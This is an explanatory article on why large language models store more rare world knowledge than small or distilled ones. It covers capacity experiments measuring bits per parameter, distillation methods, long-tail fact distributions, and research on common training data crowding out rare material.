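# Why large language models hold world knowledge that small distilled models lack, and how to divide work between them

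## What parameters, world knowledge and distillation are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers release these networks in very different sizes. Large models answer many questions about rare facts that small ones get wrong, including small models trained on a large model's output. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) shows the difference by testing models of several sizes on 1,293 questions about Swedish public figures and sports events. When asked which sport people compete in at O-Ringen, a Swedish orienteering event, the version of Google's Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters answered "orienteering", while the version with 4 billion described a "martial art and obstacle course" competition.

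On all the questions in Swedish, the 27-billion-parameter model recalled 25 percent of the answers, the 4-billion one 12 percent and the smallest, at 270 million, about 2 percent. This measure is lenient because it counts any reply that contains the right words, whatever else is in it. Size was not the only influence, since EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model with stronger coverage of Swedish, reached 23 percent.

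When a small model lacks a fact, it may invent an answer or say that it does not know. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked several models who first produced liquid helium. Gemma-3 4B named William Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh, while the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 replied that it did not know. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size the company has not disclosed, correctly named Heike Kamerlingh Onnes.

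### Parameters, tokens and bits

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a model's size is how many it has. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes model families that range from under a billion parameters to many trillions, so "large" and "small" are relative. Gemma-3 27B is the large model in Kunz's comparison, but it is small compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

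Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable next time. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's examples show how predicting the end of a sentence can teach a model both that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* and that the square root of 4 is 2. Each appearance of a fact in the training data is one exposure to it. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Parametric knowledge is whatever the finished model can state from its parameters alone, without search or documents.

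A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Nine such answers can single out one possibility among 2⁹, or 512. Li applies this to the year an institution opened. If we know only that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 candidates, so identifying the exact year takes about 9 bits. General knowledge can narrow the range, but it cannot determine the exact year.

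Storage capacity is the most information, in bits, that a model's parameters can hold. Li, citing earlier experiments, puts it at about two to four bits per parameter. A model's file is larger than its storage capacity because computers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number. A 4-billion-parameter model therefore fills about 8 gigabytes of disk but holds far less than 8 gigabytes of facts.

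Many recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The active count largely determines how much computation each token requires, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. Li found that the total also predicts factual recall better than the active count does.

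### Facts, know-how and procedural skill

People use the word "knowledge" for several abilities that behave differently when a model shrinks.

Some facts cannot be derived from anything else. Li's example is Hackergame, the University of Science and Technology of China's annual computer-security contest, which began in 2014. A model cannot work out that year by reasoning about contests, universities or China, so it must either have stored the year or read it somewhere.

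Procedural skill is the ability to carry out an operation, such as arithmetic, parsing or following instructions, on new inputs. The method for adding two numbers takes only a few lines to write down, but it works for any pair, including pairs that no training text contains. Li argues that this is why better designs and training methods can fit more skill into fewer parameters, while a list of founding years can't be compressed in the same way.

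Practical know-how falls somewhere between the two. For example, an experienced user of a rarely used software library knows that one function has to run before another, that a certain error message means a file is outdated, and that the default setting fails on large inputs. A capable newcomer could work out part of this from the code, but the rest is historical accident, mentioned in perhaps three forum threads. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes such thinly documented practice in its survey of rare knowledge, along with diagnostic workflows and legal procedures. It cites a medical study in which open-source models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases, even though the prompts described the patients' signs of illness. Kunz's and Li's questions test knowledge of facts, which is easy to mark right or wrong, so their scores are at best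 indirect evidence about know-how.

### The long tail

People write down some facts far more often than others. Badhe and colleagues describe the distribution of facts in web text as roughly Zipfian. In the simplest Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to 1/k.

The long tail is the many facts and tasks that each appear only rarely in the training text. Suppose a body of text covers a million facts and mentions the most common one a million times, the second 500,000 times, the thousandth 1,000 times and the millionth once. If the counts keep to this pattern, there are about 14.4 million mentions in total. The thousand most common facts get 52 percent of them, while the 900,000 facts that each appear fewer than ten times get 16 percent.

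If users asked about facts as often as the text mentions them, a model that knew only the thousand most frequently mentioned facts, one in a thousand of the total, would answer half the questions on a test drawn from their queries. Learning the next 9,000 facts would add about 16 percentage points to its score, and another 16 points would take 90,000 more facts.

How well a model recalls a fact depends on the model's size and on how often the fact appears in its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that models recalled scholarly references more accurately when they had more parameters and when their training data contained more on the topic. When both were low, the models produced formulaic inventions ("templated fabrication"). Large models also make things up, but about rarer topics. When Li asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about the Hackergame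 contest, it correctly gave 2014 as the first year but made up the titles of the challenges.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Bergmann's *What is knowledge distillation?* traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Caruana and colleagues, who used hundreds of classifiers to label a large dataset and then trained a single compact network on the labels. Hinton and colleagues developed the technique further in 2015 and gave it its name. Developers of language models now use three forms of distillation, which differ in what the teacher supplies and where the training text comes from.

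The form closest to Hinton's has the student match the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same passage. At each position the teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the student does the same, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to be made small as

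loss = −Σ q(a) log p(a),

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Imagine a sentence that breaks off at "Participants in O-Ringen compete in", and treat each sport as one token. The teacher gives orienteering 0.90, running 0.07 and skiing 0.03; the student gives them 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. With natural logarithms the loss is 2.15. It would fall to 0.39, the lowest value possible here, if the student copied the teacher exactly.

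The probabilities of the losing candidates also carry information. In Bergmann's example, an image classifier is far more likely to mistake a fox for a dog than for a sandwich, and a student trained on those probabilities learns something about how the teacher groups things. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes, some way of lining up the two models' tokens.

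Training on text that the teacher wrote avoids both requirements. A developer collects a large set of prompts and has the teacher answer them, often with its reasoning written out. The student then learns to predict those answers token by token. Song and Zheng credit this form to Kim and Rush, who described it in 2016. Anyone who can query a closed model can do it, if the provider's terms allow. However, the student is exposed to a fact only when a prompt leads the teacher to write it down, and mathematics problems will seldom elicit facts about Swedish orienteering. The student also trains only on the teacher's text, so if it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a point that its training did not cover.

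On-policy distillation addresses that last weakness by having the teacher score the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. Training then makes the student less likely to repeat tokens that the teacher found much less probable than the student did. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, treated the question as plain arithmetic and failed to account for the ice melting. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, gave low scores to the tokens that began each mistake in the reasoning. The final answer was also wrong but received no penalty, because it followed from everything the student had already written.

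Scores of this kind are better at correcting what the student already writes than at teaching it something it lacks. Song and Zheng point out that marking down a token does not identify a better one, so when the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose, an alternative to which the student gives almost no probability receives little direct help. One example is the name of a person or place that was not in the student's training data. Some versions of the method address this by also showing the student the tokens the teacher would have preferred.

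### Three views of the gap

A model can also use information from outside its parameters. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input. When models share a task, the planner breaks it into steps. The executor carries out the steps, for instance by writing code or running searches, and the reviewer checks the result. Escalation means passing a task from a small model to a larger one when the small one fails or is unsure.

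Researchers and developers hold three views of the knowledge gap. Li defends the storage view, that facts take up room in the parameters, so a small model has to leave out facts that a large one can hold. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues for the crowding-out view, that common material overwrites rare material while a small model trains, even when its parameters could have held both. The look-it-up view is that the gap matters little in practice, because a small model can reason well and fetch the facts it lacks.

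These views differ on four questions, one of which is whether newer models hold more facts per parameter than older ones. A model's capability density is the size of the reference model that would match its benchmark scores, divided by its own actual size. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model that performs like an older 70-billion-parameter one has a density of 10. Capability density has risen quickly, but Li denies that the number of facts stored per parameter has risen with it.

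What distillation can pass on depends on what limits the student. If the limit is capacity, the student cannot learn more facts than its parameters can hold, whichever teacher is used. But if common material crowds out rare material, repeating the rare material more often in the training text might help the student retain some of it.

The view that a small model can look up what it doesn't know depends mostly on whether search or longer reasoning can replace stored knowledge, including the know-how needed to decide what to search for and which results to distrust. The remaining practical question is which roles in a shared task (planner, executor or reviewer) need the large model.

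## The view that facts take up room in the parameters

A fact that can't be inferred from other facts takes a minimum amount of storage. Suppose a model has to learn the opening years of a million institutions, and each year is equally likely to be any of 512. There are 512 to the power of a million possible lists of answers. Two models with identical parameters give identical answers, so a model that can learn any of these lists perfectly needs different parameters for each one. Distinguishing that many settings takes 9 million bits, or 9 bits per institution, whatever the architecture or training method.

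A fact takes fewer bits to store when other knowledge narrows the range of possible answers. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on a table of real companies could sometimes give the longitude of a company they had never seen, because its name contained the name of a region. Storing the longitude of such a company therefore takes fewer bits, but storing its registration number does not.

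The storage view is based on this minimum number of bits, but counting bits does not show how much room a model has. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits, and only experiments can show how much of that a trained network uses for facts.

### Two bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many bits of fact a web page contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people whose biographies had a known information content. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The names came from a pool of 160 million. A program chose each person's attributes at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. There are about 2^47.6 possible combinations, so each person's attributes contain about 47.6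 bits of information beyond the name.

The program then wrote the attributes as English sentences in varying order, using fifty templates for each attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on only these biographies. Most models followed the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

To count what a model had learned, they looked at the probability it gave to each correct answer. A birth city is worth log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, to someone who knows nothing about the person. If the trained model gives the right city a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the model has learned 6.6 bits. Filler such as "received mentorship and guidance" counts for nothing. For N people and P parameters, the measure is

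bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − u_name) + (log₂ S₀ − u_value)] / P,

where N₀ is the 160 million possible names, S₀ is the 2^47.6 possible sets of attributes, and the two u terms are the average uncertainty, in bits, that the model still has about a name and a set of attributes. A perfect model has no uncertainty left about the attributes. It still cannot know which of the N people the next biography will describe, so u_name never falls below log₂ N. For 10 million people, perfect knowledge comes to 10 million × (4 + 47.6), or 516 million bits.

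After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored 2 bits per parameter at every dataset size, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that had to learn no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything. Depth and width made little difference. Designs based on Llama and Mistral gave about the same result. So did a version of GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, although researchers had commonly thought those layers stored the facts.

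With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and the Llama and Mistral designs did up to 1.3 times worse than GPT-2. A fact that appears 100 times in the training text therefore takes about twice as much room as one that appears 1,000 times.

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantisation, storing each parameter in fewer bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, going from 16 bits to 8 removed almost no knowledge, but going to 4 reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The 4-bit copy took up half as much disk space as the 8-bit one but held only about a third as much knowledge. The researchers tried only one method of quantising after training, and suggest that a good 4-bit model may need quantisation during training.

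Mixture-of-experts models kept most of their capacity. A version with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. This fits Li's finding that a released model's total size predicts its factual recall better than its active size does.

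Low-quality data did the most damage. Allen-Zhu and Li built a training text in which one-eighth of the tokens described the people to be learned. The rest was junk describing 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to be learned. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models' capacity for them was 20 times lower than without the junk. After 300 exposures, it was still 3 times lower. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did no harm. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the drop in capacity at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. The models had learned next to nothing about the junk people, so the junk cannot have been filling the parameters. It slowed the learning of everything else, which is closer to what the crowding-out view predicts.

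A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models to answer questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. The models could answer questions about nearly everyone whose biography they had memorised, though models at the limit of their capacity did modestly worse. This worked because each person's facts had appeared in many wordings. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models stored almost as many bits but could answer almost no questions. Rare facts on the web often appear in only one or two wordings, so a real model may store some of them without being able to use them to answer any question.

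### Why random strings give 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured models' capacity by training them on random text, which contained no facts. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string gives its tokens high probabilities, and a compression program can use those probabilities to store the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised, so if a string shrinks from 704 bits to 4, the model has memorised 700 bits.

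Researchers trained small models, from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on more and more strings until the total memorised stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

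The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token of a string, and their model only had to predict each token from the ones before it. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, and their models had to produce the right attribute for a given name, whatever sentence the name appeared in. Learning to read and write those sentences also takes up parameters, but it doesn't count towards the 2 bits.

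Learning English cannot be the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on triples such as "Paris, capital of, France", with one token per item and no sentences. They still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts. They required the model to get every fact right, whereas Morris and colleagues gave models more strings than they could hold and counted partial memory. The stricter standard probably explains part of the difference. Two bits per parameter is the better figure for estimating how many facts a model can recall on request.

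Basareh and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the idea that storage grows in proportion to size. The width their models needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and at 49,920 facts the layers of the network contained just 4,617 parameters. But each entity had its own token, and each token had its own row in the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. That table grew with the number of facts until it held 99 percent of all the parameters. If all parameters are counted, storage levels off at about 2 bits per parameter, even after up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. The total is the relevant count for a user choosing between a small and a large model, because all the parameters have to fit in memory. Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several shared tokens, and it is still unknown whether the layers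 could store facts in so few parameters under that restriction.

### What fits in 3 billion and in 1 trillion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters holds 6 billion bits and one with 1 trillion holds 2 trillion. If each fact takes 50 bits, the small model can hold at most 120 million facts and the large one 40 billion. The 50 bits are an assumption, roughly the number needed for all of one invented person's attributes. A single year could therefore take far fewer, while the exact conditions that trigger a software bug could take more. A different assumption changes both totals but leaves the large model with 333 times as many facts.

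Lu and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2024 from real data. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could recall with at least 95 percent accuracy, and measured it for models of up to 500 million parameters. Capacity grew in proportion to size, and a line fitted to their smaller models correctly predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger. From runs on Wikidata, a public database of facts, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters, not counting the embedding table, to hold all 15 billion entries after 100 passes through the data. That is 67 parameters per fact, which is close to the estimate in the example above given how differently the two groups counted. The example uses 25 parameters per fact, or 50 at the lower rate of 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures.

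Real models hold less than these totals. Most facts in the long tail get far fewer than 100 exposures, and Lu and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 passes through the data a model could hardly memorise any facts accurately. Grammar, reasoning and every other skill also use the same parameters. Some facts take up room twice. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative, it learned no more efficiently than if the two sets of facts had been unrelated.

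This last kind of waste may be avoidable. Basareh and colleagues built datasets in which half of the facts were the reverse of the other half, such as "A is B's sibling" and "B is A's sibling". Their models stored these facts in less space, but only after a thorough search for the best training settings. The more limited tuning common in earlier work produced no such saving.

One result is also hard to explain by capacity alone. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. By the same reckoning, Gemma-3 27B has room for nearly four times that much, yet it recalled only a quarter of the answers in Kunz's Swedish test. Capacity could still be the reason if the web contains far more than Wikipedia and the parameters are full of other things. But no one has counted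 the bits in a web-sized training text, so for now the capacity figures are better as upper limits than as predictions.

### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

Test scores grow much more slowly than model size, even if storage grows in proportion to it. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA without any documents to read. Scores rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in size, from 29.1 percent with 220 million parameters to 35.9 with 770 million, 43.4 with 3 billion and 50.1 with 11 billion.

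The long tail explains how both can be true. In a training text that covers M facts and follows the 1/k pattern, a model that holds the K most common facts covers this share of all mentions:

share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ (ln K + 0.58) / (ln M + 0.58).

If K is proportional to the number of parameters P, then ln K equals ln P plus a constant, and the share of mentions covered rises linearly with ln P. Each tenfold increase in P adds 2.30 / (ln M + 0.58) to the share, or 8.2 percentage points for a text that covers a trillion facts. For that text, the small model with its 120 million facts would cover 68 percent of mentions. The large model, with 40 billion facts, would cover 89 percent, a gain of only 21 points from 333 times as many facts.

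The result depends on how the test-writer chooses the questions. The derivation needs questions drawn in proportion to mentions. Taking equal numbers of questions from each tenfold band of frequency comes to almost the same thing, because under a 1/k distribution each band accounts for about the same share of mentions. Other choices give very different scores for the same two models:

| How the questions are drawn | 3 billion parameters (120 million facts) | 1 trillion parameters (40 billion facts) |
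|---|---|---|
| In proportion to mentions | 68% | 89% |
| Every fact equally likely | 0.012% | 4% |
| In proportion to mentions, leaving out the 120 million most common facts | 0% | 64% |

When every fact is equally likely to be tested, the score rises in proportion to model size. When the test leaves out common facts, the small model fails completely and the large one does fairly well. A benchmark of popular questions can therefore make two models look similar even if one holds hundreds of times as many facts as the other.

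The derivation also assumes that models learn the most frequently mentioned facts first. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many. They also found that TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. Its questions are spread over several bands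 of frequency but leave out the rarest facts, so we would expect the logarithmic pattern in the T5 scores.

On rare questions, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models also rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, although their introduction gives the figure as 10^15. The line shows how slowly those particular models learned rare facts as they grew, and neither number can be the space that the facts require. At 2 bits per parameter, 10^18 parameters would hold 40 quadrillion facts of 50 bits each, far more than the test could require.

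A straight line also doesn't prove that storage grows in proportion to size. If K grew as the square root of P, log K would still rise in a straight line with log P, at half the slope. *Predictable Confabulations* proposes slower growth of this kind, in which a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other facts stored in overlapping form. With the paper's reference values, a model with ten times as many parameters would recall about 2.6 times as many facts.

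The same paper estimates that the frequency of scholarly topics falls off as 1/k^1.23, somewhat faster than 1/k. With that exponent and a very long list of facts, a model that holds ten times as many facts still misses 59 percent of the mentions that the smaller model missed, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The paper's fitted curve for 16 released models is S-shaped for a different reason, which is that scores must stay between 0 and 1, but it is also nearly straight in the middle.

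### From invented biographies to real text

Several experiments have used data closer to real text. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 biographies of each invented person, with varied wording and irrelevant details. Capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter, though slightly lower because the details took up room. Lu and colleagues used facts about real companies, but each fact was a separate training example with fixed wording, which is still far from a web page.

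Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with passages from the web. As the dataset grew, the models memorised more about individual passages until they approached the capacity measured with random strings, so the limit seems to apply to real text too. After that, they held less about particular passages and more general patterns that helped with all of them. Passages with rare words were memorised best. In a 20-million-parameter model trained mostly on English, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and that repeated passages are more likely to be reproduced.

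The weakest step in the argument is extrapolating to larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li, and Lu and colleagues, measured capacity in models of up to about 500 million parameters, and Morris and colleagues only up to 20 million. A trillion-parameter model is at least 2,000 times larger. The experiments also showed models every fact the same number of times, whereas web text repeats some facts more often than others.

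Roberts and colleagues' work with T5 suggests how far a real model can be from its limit. They trained the 11-billion-parameter version further to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, and its score on the quiz questions rose from 50.1 to 60.5 percent. Judging by the scores of the other T5 models, a model would have to be about seven times larger to gain as much from size alone.

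## The view that rare material is crowded out during training

The extra training raised T5's quiz scores without adding parameters, so the original training had probably failed to teach the model some facts it could have learned. Huang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the mix of training data, which may keep a small model from learning a rare skill that it would have learned from more suitable data.

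### A limit that more data does not remove

Their argument starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It gives a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, as

L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. As D grows without limit, the last term shrinks to nothing, but A / N^α stays the same. A small model therefore keeps an error that a larger one can reduce.

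The larger model can do better even with limited data. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between parameters and data, the data term is α/β times the parameter term. With the exponents that Huang and colleagues use, 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, such a model overtakes a small model with unlimited data once it is about four times the size. Lower exponents, such as 0.34 and 0.28, raise the multiple to about ten.

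Nobody has trained a model on unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold in that case. An average loss also cannot show which parts of the text the small model fails to learn, so they built a much simpler network to find out.

### Which features a small model keeps

The simple network learns up to 32 tasks at once. In each task, it receives a list of 1,024 numbers and must predict certain weighted sums of them. These sums are the task's features, and no two tasks share any. The network compresses the 1,024 numbers into N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output stage for each task works from those N. The network can therefore keep at most N features across all tasks.

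A feature's strength is the amount by which the error on its task falls when the network keeps it. Huang and colleagues define

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature,

and prove that the network makes the smallest overall error by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose that one task makes up 95 percent of the data and another 5 percent, and that each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which puts it in fifth place. If the rare task's share rises to 15 percent, the same feature comes third:

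| Place | Rare task at 5% of the data | Rare task at 15% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, first feature: 0.950 | common, first feature: 0.850 |
| 2 | common, second feature: 0.238 | common, second feature: 0.213 |
| 3 | common, third feature: 0.106 | **rare, first feature: 0.150** |
| 4 | common, fourth feature: 0.059 | common, third feature: 0.094 |
| 5 | **rare, first feature: 0.050** | common, fourth feature: 0.053 |

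At 5 percent, a network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task, even though a network of width 1 trained on that task alone would remove 61 percent of the error. At 15 percent, a width of 3 is enough, but a network of that width then keeps two features for the common task instead of three, and removes 76 percent of that task's error instead of 83 percent.

When Huang and colleagues trained such networks, the error on each task closely followed this rule. A complex task spreads its signal over many weak features, so it needs a wider network than a simple task of the same frequency. Training for 1 million steps instead of 100,000 did not help the narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

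This result is closer to the storage view than the phrase "crowding out" suggests. A narrow network runs out of room, and task frequencies determine what it leaves out. The toy model also shows that a network can fail completely at a task that would have fitted easily, because keeping more detail about common tasks reduces the average error more than learning that task would.

### The update-and-forget cycle

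The same paper describes how this happens. After each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would most reduce the error on that batch. A batch with rare examples shifts the parameters towards the rare feature, but the batches that follow contain only common examples, and their gradients can undo the shift.

Common examples produce large gradients only while the network still makes errors on them. Huang and colleagues prove that

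size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2 × √(u₁ × R),

where u₁ is the utility of the strongest common feature and R is the error that remains on the common tasks, weighted by their frequency. In a wide network, R falls almost to zero, so later batches hardly disturb what the network has learned about rare tasks. In a narrow one, R stays large.

A network keeps a rare feature only if it has higher utility than the weakest common feature it would replace. In the example with 5 percent rare data, the weakest common feature at width 4 has a utility of 0.059 and the rare feature has 0.050, so training keeps restoring the common one. At width 5, the weakest common feature would have a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature replaces it.

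The paper also works out the simplest case, a single neuron shared by two tasks. With a training step size of η, a small shift towards the rare task is multiplied by about (1 − 2η)^G over the next G steps on the common task. If η = 0.01, 82 percent of the shift remains after 10 steps and 13 percent after 100.

To test whether forgetting matters apart from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. After each batch, narrow networks briefly learned the rare task and then forgot it before the next batch, a pattern they call an "update-and-forget loop". Wide networks retained part of what they had learned and built on it. Longer gaps reduced final performance at every width, but much more in narrow networks. What a small model learns therefore depends on the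 spacing of examples as well as their number.

### Tests on models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues then trained five real language models, using the open OLMo design, on Dolma, a public collection of text. They call the models 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, though the models actually have between 7 million and 4.7 billion parameters. They trained them on up to 210 billion tokens, in about 50,000 batches.

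They inserted two artificial tasks into this text that ordinary writing could not teach. They assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99 to each of 100 randomly chosen tokens, such as "resort" and "zebrafish". In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, and a third token indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. To answer the other half, a model has to work out the hidden order or arithmetic.

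The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. At roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, a larger model mainly needed less data to reach the same result. At one example per batch, or one in about 4 million tokens, the smaller models' error on the task stopped falling, one model after another, while the larger models continued to learn. On the addition task, only the larger models progressed from memorising the training pairs to answering new ones, and only at the higher frequencies.

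The tasks take little capacity to store. The order of 100 tokens amounts to about 525 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter even the smallest model could hold that more than 20,000 times over. The small models failed because ordinary text took up their parameters or kept changing them.

Huang and colleagues looked inside the models for signs of both. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the 100 tokens lay in order along a single direction in the numbers passed between layers. When they moved a token elsewhere along that direction, the answer changed as expected 96 percent of the time. For addition, they counted wave-like patterns that earlier research had found in models that do this kind of arithmetic. Larger models, and models that saw the tasks more often, developed these structures sooner and more fully.

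They also compared the gradients from ordinary text with the direction that would best improve the comparison task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 20M model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09, so unrelated text kept changing the neurons the task relied on. In the 1B model, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied by 0.02. This fits the idea of interference but is weaker evidence than the withholding experiment, since a positive similarity would sometimes help the task. As expected, withholding hurt performance on this task too, and OLMo models that saw 100 comparison examples every 100 batches ended up worse at it than models that saw one in every batch.

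Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. They regard their account as part of the explanation, along with limits on what small models can represent and the fact that large models learn more from each example. Their artificial tasks also had nothing in common with the surrounding text. Real rare skills usually share a good deal with common ones, as one programming language does with another, so a small model may learn them more easily.

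### A threshold for rare facts

Recall of facts follows a similar pattern. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 percent of the training text or less. Above 30 percent, its recall rose steadily. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's recall jumped from near zero at a 30 percent share to 80 percent at a 40 percent share.

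Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies making up 20 percent of the training data, Gu and colleagues continued training the 70-million-parameter model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the model's recall was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on biographies alone, needed only 1,000 exposures to each biography to fill their capacity. Lack of room for the biographies cannot explain the difference, because at about 50 bits each they contain 16 million bits in total, a little over a tenth of what 70 million parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

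Gu and colleagues explain this with a calculation about the value of space. A model of limited capacity reduces its average error most by using each bit of capacity where it helps most. Web text has endless further detail to learn, but each additional bit spent on it helps less than the one before. A small model still gains a lot from learning more about ordinary text, so a rare fact is not worth the space. A large model has already learned the most useful patterns, so the rare fact becomes worth storing. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^−α, then

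lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

They tested this with biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28, so a model ten times larger learned facts about 14 times rarer. Released models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a similar trend on questions drawn from Wikidata, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

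The storage and crowding-out views can therefore be combined. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, and frequency determines which material it stores. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for a procedural skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the competition includes skills as well as facts.

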